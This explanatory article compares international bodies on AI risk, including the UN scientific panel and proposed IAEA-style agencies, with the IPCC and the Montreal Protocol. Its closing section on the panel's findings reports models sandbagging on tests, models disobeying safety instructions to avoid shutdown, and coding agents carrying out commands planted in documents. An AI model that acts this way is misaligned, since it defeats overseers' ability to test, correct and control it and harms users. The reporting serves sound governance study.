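# International bodies that study AI risk, compared with treaty organisations and proposed agencies modelled on the IAEA

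## What gives an international body its powers

International bodies that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) differ most in their powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025, may gather evidence and publish a report, but no government or company has to admit its members or act on their findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has worked since 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and prevent its military use, may inspect nuclear plants in states that have agreed to inspections, and those states are legally obliged to admit its inspectors.

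Governments have so far set up several AI bodies that resemble the panel and none that resembles the inspectorate, though proposals tend to favour the inspectorate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and noted that nuclear models appear to dominate where the concern is global catastrophe or international security.

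A study body, such as the UN panel, assesses evidence but cannot oblige anyone to act on its assessment. A treaty organisation is created by an agreement that binds the states that join it. Each body's founding document sets its mandate, which consists of its tasks and the limits on them.

### Three legal foundations

A rule is binding if it creates a legal obligation for a state, whether or not anyone can enforce it. States have no government above them, so a rule normally binds a state only if that state consented to it. How far states have consented to an international body's rules depends on how governments set up the body.

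The simplest way to create an international body is for an existing organisation to pass a resolution. The UN panel was created this way, as was the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the early 1960s to write food standards. A resolution can give the new body a mandate, members and some of the parent organisation's money. It normally cannot give the body rights against states, because the parent organisation has none to pass on. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation to governments. The Security Council is the exception, since its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member state, and in 1991 it used that power to send weapons inspectors into Iraq. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and these include the United States and China, where most developers of frontier AI (the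 most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are based. The Council could therefore hardly send inspectors to either country unless that country wanted them.

A treaty gives an international body powers by securing states' consent in advance. Governments negotiate and sign a text, each state ratifies it under its own constitution, and the treaty enters into force once enough have done so. Members can agree to admit inspectors, pay contributions, or accept majority decisions they oppose. Jianyun Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues for a treaty-based AI organisation. Huang considers treaty authority indispensable to credible enforcement, but grants that negotiations take years and often end in deadlock when members are at different stages of development. Huang therefore proposes a framework convention, a treaty of general duties to which states add stricter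 protocols as they agree on them. Even a well-designed treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined it. It also rarely binds companies directly, so a government that has promised safety tests must still pass a law requiring its developers to run them.

Governments can also cooperate without a legal instrument. The G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies, have no founding treaty; their leaders meet, issue a statement and start projects. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, count such groups as international institutions, alongside formal organisations and the small secretariats that serve a treaty. Informal agreement is quick and lets the founders choose who joins, but it creates no obligation, and a change of government can end it. Some loose arrangements become more formal over time. Maas and Villalobos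 cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which grew into the World Trade Organization. They also observe that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements, which matters a good deal for AI because American companies lead the field.

Most existing international arrangements for AI are non-binding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, and that many researchers think them insufficient for that reason.

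### Weak treaties and strong clubs

A body can be weak with a treaty or strong without one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The ban is binding under international law, but the convention has no inspectors, and no standing body is responsible for detecting violations. The convention's Implementation Support Unit is a handful of officials who help with meetings and paperwork. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that attempts to negotiate a system of checks failed.

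The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and no treaty underlies it. Many states that are not full members still adopt its standards because, according to Ho and colleagues, they see doing so as in their own interest. Part of that incentive comes from the FATF itself, which reviews national rules and publicly names countries that fall short, making foreign banks wary of them.

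Many bodies fall between these two. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), allows a state to depart from an aviation standard if it notifies the organisation of the difference. Huang's post on Völkerrechtsblog attributes the near-universal adoption of the standards to this modest duty and the peer pressure it creates. That is a generous reading, because airlines and airports also have commercial reasons to want the same rules everywhere. The International Telecommunication Union cannot compel anyone to follow its technical recommendations, but national regulators copy them into their own rules, which are binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety uses the Codex commission's food standards as a benchmark, so a government that imposes stricter rules on imports may have to defend them with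 scientific evidence.

The influence of a body that only studies AI depends largely on whether someone with legal power has agreed to use its findings, or has a reason to.

### Five functions

Arguments about an "international AI agency" often run together tasks that need very different powers.

Assessing evidence means establishing what experts know and where they disagree. A body that does this usually aims to inform governments' choices without recommending one. It needs information but no authority over states. Maas and Villalobos report an objection from Bak-Coleman and others that researchers who study the effects of digital technology often cannot access the data, whereas climate science has rich data and well-understood mechanisms.

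Advising and coordinating go a step further, because they aim to bring governments towards a common response. A forum can do this by giving governments a place to bargain and by putting pressure on those that lag behind. With a broader membership, governments are more likely to settle on the least that all of them can accept.

Setting a standard means writing down what a developer or regulator should do, in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether they had done it. The standard may be binding or not. For AI, the harder problem is keeping up with the technology. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is slow, and that a model at the frontier one year can be outdated and widely available the next.

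Verification means checking, through inspection, measurement or records, whether a state or company does what it has promised. Ho and colleagues order the options by how intrusive they are. The mildest is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. The FATF and ICAO go further and examine whether a country has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it applies them. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would detect and visit large data centres, partly following the model of safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and monitoring for nuclear material. Agreement becomes harder to reach with each step. States fear that rivals will cheat in secret, but they also fear that inspectors will leak secrets to those rivals, so stricter inspection could ease the first fear while worsening the second. Ho and colleagues see some hope in advanced AI's need for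 a great deal of computing power, which makes large projects easier to track, and in automated monitoring that could examine a training run without exposing its contents.

Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach, which international bodies seldom do themselves. They may make a formal finding of non-compliance, meaning that a party has broken an obligation, and leave the response to states. The measures that Ho and colleagues discuss for AI all rely on states in this way. Governments could withhold AI technology or computing resources from states outside the regime, or restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from places that lack certification by ICAO.

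Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN offers a platform for coordination, standards bodies turn principles into technical requirements, national governments write and enforce obligations, and independent evaluators verify compliance. It is still unsettled who has the power to enforce rules across borders.

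### Seven questions for any body

The name of an institution reveals little about which of these functions it can perform. The answers to seven questions reveal more.

- What is its legal basis: a resolution, a treaty, or an understanding between governments?
- Who are its members, and who appoints them? In the International Labour Organization employers and workers vote alongside governments; on a scientific panel governments may nominate the experts or leave the choice to others.
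- What information may it see? It may have to make do with published research, or receive what companies volunteer, or hold a right to demand records and enter premises.
- How does it decide? A rule of consensus lets a single government hold up a text. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), states' representatives go through key documents line by line.
- What does it produce? A report, a recommendation, a standard, a certificate and a finding of non-compliance carry very different weight.
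- What happens if a state or company ignores it? Possible answers run from nothing at all, through embarrassment, to lost trade or a referral to the Security Council.
- Who pays, and who does the work? Members of CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, contribute in proportion to national income under a convention, which gives it a steadier footing than a body that lives on donations and unpaid experts.

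The sources of an international body's power can conflict. Ho and colleagues expect a scientific commission with wide geographic representation to gain legitimacy but perhaps lose some of its ability to reach a meaningful consensus, because AI has no discipline as settled as climate science to protect the experts from pressure by their governments. A small group of advanced states could act faster but might find it harder to persuade other states to join later.

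### Two maps of the proposals

Much of the current debate goes back to two surveys from 2023. One was written by Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven researchers from universities and from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that any international AI regime would have to govern. The group included Yoshua Bengio, who went on to lead the International AI Safety Report. Their survey lists eight tasks for international institutions. Four concern the technology itself: researching safety, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and providing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

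"International Institutions for Advanced AI" describes four possible institutions and the weaknesses of each. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus as the IPCC does, but with much less research to draw on. The IPCC's assessment at the time drew on 14,000 papers and 234 scientists from 66 states. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states meet them and possibly monitor compliance, if states could be persuaded to take part. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced systems to countries that cannot build them, but could also spread dangerous capabilities. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for safety work, but might draw those researchers away from the companies that have the most capable models.

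In a broader review, Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models. They found that most proposals are vague and leave out the specific attributes an institution would need to do its job. The overview table in *International AI institutions*, a summary of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, has sixteen entries under enforcement and only three under scientific consensus-building. Governments have done nearly the reverse, favouring bodies that build scientific consensus over bodies that enforce rules.

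| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Closest model in Ho and colleagues | Familiar precedent | State of affairs for AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Exists: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part | G7, G20 | Exists: the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the G7's Hiroshima Process, the UN's Global Dialogue |
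| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, FATF | In part: the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but no body that certifies states |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | IAEA | Does not exist |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | Financial Stability Board | No organisation; a dialogue between the United States and China |
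| International joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN | In part: cooperation between government testing institutes, but no joint laboratory on CERN's scale |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | An aim of the new World AI Cooperation Organization |

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of these bodies and the hardest to classify. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that WAICO now has 38 founding members. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among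 the original signatories. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* considers this no reason to dismiss WAICO, since it could shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. WAICO rests on a treaty, but its announced purposes are cooperation and shared benefit, and Xinhua mentions no power to inspect. Huang had hoped WAICO would monitor compliance and make binding decisions.

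That leaves the enforcement row empty. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). At the close of the summit he was more cautious, asking member states to begin discussions (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

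## Climate and ozone panels: how expert assessment reaches law

Since the late 1980s, governments have relied on two sets of experts to assess damage to the atmosphere. The IPCC, which two UN bodies founded in 1988, reports on climate change. Three smaller panels under the 1987 Montreal Protocol report on the ozone layer, which shields life from harmful ultraviolet light. All four are study bodies, but the ozone panels report to governments that must, under the treaty, review their controls on harmful chemicals at least every four years and can tighten them without a new round of ratifications. Proposals for a scientific body on AI usually take the IPCC as their model, although there is no comparable procedure for acting on its reports.

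### From outline to final draft

The IPCC's members are countries, and their delegates take all major decisions in plenary sessions. The scientists write the reports but have no vote on them.

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected leadership (the Bureau) nominate experts, and the Bureau chooses among them. These experts draft an outline. The governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, timetable and budget. *IPCC Process*, an archived guide, describes how more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo in March 2009 to scope a special report on adaptation, and how the governments took up their advice in Antalya a month later.

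*Governmental approval*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, describes governments trying to keep topics out of IPCC discussions at this early stage. Some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", partly because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The Bureau of the relevant working group selects among them and may add experts whom nobody nominated. It has to aim for a range of views, regions and experience, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries. For the 2013 volume on physical science, Hicks and Ward, in *IPCC report writing process*, count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, with more than 600 further contributors.

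The authors assess existing literature, most of it peer-reviewed, and do no new research for the report. They must point out where well-supported views differ. They use standard phrases to express how confident they are, based on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement.

Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on a revised draft for at least eight more weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. Review editors, who cannot have written or reviewed the chapter they oversee, check that the result is balanced and complete. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can see which changes each government asked for and which were made.

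### Approval line by line

Governments have most control over the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of each volume. Delegates discuss it line by line and must agree on the wording. They do not negotiate the text of the chapters behind it. By "accepting" a chapter, they indicate that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover of a full volume carries a notice that governments have not approved it in detail.

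The summary must agree with the chapters, and the lead authors advise the delegates on whether it does. After the session, the authors may make substantive changes to the chapters only where needed to match the approved summary, and they must list those changes.

The sixth assessment, the last full cycle, took about seven and a half years, from the election of a new Bureau in October 2015 to the final Synthesis Report in March 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) gives five to seven years as typical. The paper, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School, grew out of an expert workshop on how to organise such assessments for AI.

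This effort leads governments to treat the findings as their own. A delegate who has accepted a sentence about warming in an IPCC plenary cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation as the opinion of foreign scientists. Pouget and colleagues say that having 195 countries approve the summaries helps the findings enter national and international policy. They also value the process itself, because the officials who take part go on to work in other negotiations.

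Needing the approval of nearly two hundred governments tends to make the text cautious, and critics have accused the IPCC of understating climate impacts for the sake of compromise. Approval also doesn't commit any government to act. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review progress every five years, using IPCC reports among other sources, but each country sets its own target.

### A treaty with a duty to review

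The ozone regime began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which asked states to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited some chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. It gave developing countries a grace period.

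The negotiators expected their first limits to need revision. *Article 6*, in the UN Environment Programme's online text of the treaty, requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years from 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, who have one year to report. There are now three panels. One covers the science of ozone depletion, another covers its environmental effects, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies substitutes and their cost. The technology panel also produces a progress report every year, according to *Assessment Panels*, an archived overview.

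Under Article 6, the expert panels send their conclusions to the parties through the secretariat, with no step for governments to approve the text. The parties negotiate over the controls instead.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten limits under paragraph 9 of *Article 2*, also in UNEP's text. The secretariat must circulate any proposal for a tighter limit at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, but may vote as a last resort. The proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, which protects developing countries as a group. An earlier version of the rule, which UNEP also publishes, gave large users more weight by requiring the two-thirds to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances.

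A decision of this kind, called an adjustment, binds all parties, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General's office circulates it. No parliament has to ratify it, because the parties agreed to the procedure when they joined. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) dates the first adjustments to 29 June 1990 and their entry into force to 7 March 1991. A later set took about as long, from its adoption on 7 December 1995 to its entry into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995).

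Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. If a state has never accepted controls on a chemical, later adjustments to those controls do not bind it either. By September 2007, eight years after governments agreed the Beijing Amendment, 132 of the 191 parties had ratified it.

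### From a finding to a binding limit: HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are refrigerants that industry adopted as a temporary substitute for CFCs because they damage ozone less. Before 2007, the deadline for phasing them out was 2030 for developed countries and 2040 for developing countries.

The scientific panel reported in its 2006 assessment that the ozone layer was recovering, but 10 to 15 years behind the projections of 2002, according to a European Commission text in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2008)505-1* (2008). The parties noted the delay "with concern" in *Decision XVIII/12*, adopted in November 2006 and published by UNEP. They asked the technology panel to examine possible measures on HCFCs, including their timing, feasibility and environmental benefits, and to deliver a final report to the parties' next meeting.

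The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007) appeared in August, after governments had already taken positions. Proposals for the September meeting had to be circulated six months ahead, by mid-March. Nine countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Mauritania, Mauritius, Micronesia and the United States, had submitted six proposals, some jointly.

When the parties met in Montreal, the scientific panel told them that the treaty was working, but that one of the HCFCs was among the main contributors to current ozone depletion. The technology panel recommended a faster phase-out, which the IPCC could not have done because it must stay neutral on policy. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic given urban growth in Asia and a lack of alternatives, China pointed to the economic costs, and Japan argued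 that controlling leaks would achieve as much. The technology panel's task force had not examined whether the available alternatives were cost-effective, so its report could not settle the argument.

Countries spent most of the week negotiating money and dates, and settled both without a vote. Many developing countries wanted a late baseline (the level of use from which cuts are measured), while most developed countries wanted an early freeze. On the Friday evening they agreed on a baseline of 2009–2010 for developing countries in exchange for larger cuts. They also agreed that the treaty's Multilateral Fund, to which richer parties contribute, would cover developing countries' extra costs of compliance.

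*Annex III* (2007), the legal text on UNEP's site, sets these ceilings on annual consumption, as a share of each country's baseline:

| From 1 January | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25% | No limit yet |
| 2013 | 25% | 100% |
| 2015 | 10% | 90% |
| 2020 | 0%, with up to 0.5% for servicing old equipment until 2030 | 65% |
| 2025 | As above | 32.5% |
| 2030 | 0% | 0%, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |

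The industry body EFCTC expected the adjustment to enter into force before June 2008 (EFCTC, 2007). The first new ceiling applied from January 2010, just over three years after the parties asked for the study, and developing countries had three more years.

### How much the assessments changed

The scientists reported a problem, governments asked for options, and a binding limit followed, so the experts appear to have influenced the law. The legal text describes the decision as resting on the panels' assessments, but this is weak evidence of their influence because Article 2(9) requires adjustments to have such a basis and the parties had used the same wording in 1990.

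There were other reasons for a faster phase-out of HCFCs. The United States wanted it because HCFCs also warm the climate. EFCTC observed that the adjustment would barely affect EU countries, whose own law was already stricter. Commercial interest had helped earlier. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article, reports that the modest first limits on CFCs created a market for substitutes, and that some firms complied at a profit. The parties were able to turn a 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and then to bring the date forward to 1996.

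Tracing a decision through documents can show that a finding came first and that negotiators cited it, but not what they would have done without it. Pouget and colleagues make a broader claim, that shared scientific understanding has been a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. They compare the histories of such bodies and draw on the judgement of workshop participants, which makes the claim plausible but does not measure the effect.

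Governments can approve a report and still make little use of it. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is built much like the IPCC, and its member states also approve its summaries, though usually in less detail. It accepts a wider range of evidence than the IPCC, including indigenous knowledge and reports outside academic journals. Yet a 2019 review suggested that it needed to do more to engage important stakeholders and inform policy.

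The two older regimes have had very different results. According to the European Commission text, consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen 95% from the treaty's baselines, whereas global carbon dioxide emissions are higher now than when the IPCC began. Treaty design explains only part of the difference, because fossil fuels power most of the world economy and are far harder to replace than refrigerants.

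### Too slow for AI?

The usual objection to an IPCC for AI is that it would be too slow. If governments had run an AI assessment on the timetable of the IPCC's sixth cycle, they would have settled its outline about five years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and published the synthesis a few months after. Pouget and colleagues add that important AI research is often published without peer review and that companies keep much of the newest data private. A panel that relied on journals would therefore be late even without government review of its text.

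Some would therefore drop government approval. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is a precedent. Governments supply data for its reports and review them, but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because radiation science is relatively stable, the committee does not address economic benefits or safety standards, and it has only 31 member countries. Dropping approval might also save less time than it appears to. The IPCC allows five to seven working days for governments to approve the Synthesis Report, in a cycle that lasts several years and is mostly spent on scoping, writing and review. The larger gain would be freer wording, particularly in forecasts, where the evidence is thin and governments have most reason to interfere.

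Shorter documents are another way to speed up assessment. The IPCC's technical papers need as little as four weeks for expert and government review and no plenary approval. But they may use only material from earlier IPCC reports and the studies behind them, so they are of little help when new findings matter most. The ozone regime's technology panel is a better model for thematic briefs on AI. It received a defined question in November 2006 and produced its final report the following August. Its speed mattered because the parties were about to meet and had the power to adopt a proposal already before them. A brief on AI could be produced just as quickly, but governments have not yet agreed on a limit on AI development that they could adjust in response.

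Pouget and colleagues propose supplementing the slow process with a faster one. The UN would run a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate group of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse the questions, but the academics would control the text. Their report would be modelled on what is now the International AI Safety Report, which the British government was then running on a one-year mandate. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes this division of labour as the beginnings of a solution.

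The plan has weaknesses that its proponents acknowledge. A yearly report still needs data from companies, and they suggest that trusted intermediaries could aggregate and anonymise the data before publication. The report also needs an organisation to host it. The network of government AI testing institutes had technical knowledge but few members, the OECD had experience but a reputation as a club of rich countries, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, depended on project funding. Close ties with the UN would give the report political weight, but could also delay it or expose its findings to pressure. Formal ties may not be essential, since the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change, influenced the UN's work without them.

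Pouget and colleagues advised against giving both reports to the UN, but they thought a UN-led scientific report was the most viable choice if there could be only one. The UN panel that governments created a year later reports annually, much more often than the paper had recommended for a UN process.

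## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Unlike the IPCC, the UN panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. Its forty experts decide what it publishes, but they have no budget of their own and no right to see information that a company or government keeps private.

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body on AI that reported to the UN Secretary-General. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the advisers spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international debate and concluded that the debate needed a scientific basis. In September 2024, governments agreed to create the panel as part of a non-binding text called the Global Digital Compact. They took another eleven months to settle the panel's terms.

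### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly set the panel's terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual conference at which the panel presents its report.

The panel's task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The resolution does not ask the panel to run tests or gather new data. Each year the panel must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the report may not recommend a policy. The panel may also write thematic briefs whenever it thinks a subject needs one, without any government's approval of the subject.

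Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes all 40 members, whom the General Assembly then appoints. He must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so American and Chinese nationals can hold at most four seats between them. No member may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published or define which interests would disqualify a candidate.

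| Matter | What the resolution provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Existing research; informal consultation of outside experts | Any access to models, company records or premises |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country; up to three vice-chairs | How members settle disagreements |
| Text | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | Who reviews a draft, and how much agreement a finding needs |
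| Follow-up | Presentation at the Global Dialogue; up to two exchanges a year with the Assembly | Any duty on governments or companies to respond |
| Support | UN staff, within existing resources; voluntary donations, made public | A dedicated budget |
| Duration | Three-year terms; a possible decision on continuation during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 | What follows if the Assembly decides nothing |

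The resolution gives the panel no access to AI models and no power to request data or investigate incidents. The Assembly could not have required states to allow these things, but it could have recommended that they do so. The resolution encourages private companies to support the panel, and mentions travel costs and donations, but it does not encourage them to share information.

The panel's remit also excludes military AI, because the preamble confines the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain".

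### What negotiators left out

The panel's main tasks changed little in the last two months of negotiation. The third revision (UN General Assembly, 2025, draft of 24 June) already contained the final wording of the sentence on existing research and a single non-prescriptive report. The fourth revision (UN General Assembly, 2025, draft of 17 July) differs from the adopted text only in minor wording on conflicts of interest and on the exchanges with the Assembly.

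In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed an Advisory Council that would approve the panel's final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council could also change the report's wording, with the same majority required for each amendment. This was meant to encourage political buy-in. The resolution that governments adopted has no such council. The experts therefore have more freedom to write what they think, but governments can also disown the report more easily because their delegates have not accepted the text, as IPCC delegates do.

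The resolution also contains no rules of procedure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributes this to governments' failure to agree on detailed principles for the panel. He writes that they adopted a vague resolution out of expediency.

Oweke describes a second dispute, over the secretariat. He writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments wanted UN staff to provide administrative and logistical help without shaping the report, and did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to do this work. The resolution therefore calls for the Secretary-General to draw on staff from across the UN. Yet that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunication and cultural agencies. *Key Risk Factors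 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work but may give "substantive support" if the panel asks. This is a larger role than Oweke says governments wanted, though he took part in the negotiations and is not a neutral source.

### The vote on the members

The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates who answered the Secretary-General's open call, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* records that António Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. The list went to the Assembly eight days later.

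The General Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States requested one for the AI panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

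The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without forcing a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the United States forced a vote on an unrelated text at the same meeting, so it could have forced one on the panel too.

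Supporters mostly argued that the panel was needed, and did not address the point about the UN's competence. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the vote and asked that developing countries be fairly included in decisions about AI. Spain's delegate argued that AI makes countries depend on each other in ways that no state can govern alone. The Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes Guterres as saying that the panel would let all member states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity.

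The American accusation that the UN is regulating AI does not fit the panel, which will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to UN News (2026). The accusation applies better to the Dialogue, where governments are due to negotiate in 2027. The vote had little legal effect, because the panel places no duties on the United States and two Americans joined it as individuals. American goodwill still matters a good deal in practice, because the panel depends on what American companies choose to disclose.

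Two friendlier delegations raised problems that the resolution had left unsolved. Britain urged the new members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish them. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that the expert had close ties to Russian institutions and helped to run a large state-owned bank, which suggested a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing all 40.

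### A report in three months

The members first met in March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The schedule left little time for outside comment, and the panel presents the report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts later.

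Three people from the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the text, answering to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN. Panel members have the legal status of UN experts on mission and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

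A finding needed "a broad consensus" among the members to be included, and no member had to endorse every point. This is a looser test than the IPCC's. The report has no standard scale of confidence and does not record which findings divided the members, so a reader cannot tell a finding that all 40 thought solid from one that a large majority found plausible. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

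### Findings on evaluation, control and concentration

The members conclude that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. Developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do, and they largely design the safety tests. The law now requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, the members write, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. They cite the International AI Safety Report for this point, but Bengio also leads that report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

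The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists technical reasons to distrust test results:

- A model may have memorised the answers if they were public when developers trained it.
- Many tests have become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%.
- Some models can recognise a test, and could then do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability.
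- AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, use tools and affect their surroundings, so a test of the model alone may miss the risk.

Researchers are trying to detect hidden behaviour by examining what happens inside a model. Some of these methods need access to the model's internals, which outsiders can get only from the developer. The panel has no such access, so it cannot check the companies' results that it doubts.

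The findings on control mainly concern agents. The members write that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory experiments, models have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers have also planted harmful commands in documents and code that popular coding agents consult, and the agents carried them out in up to 84% of attempts. Many rules call for human oversight of AI, but nobody has yet turned this into a measurable requirement, with set expectations about when a person must intervene and whether an action can be reversed.

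The members add that AI increasingly helps to build AI. Developers reportedly use it to write 75% of their new code. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The members treat these results as a minimum because models have improved since.

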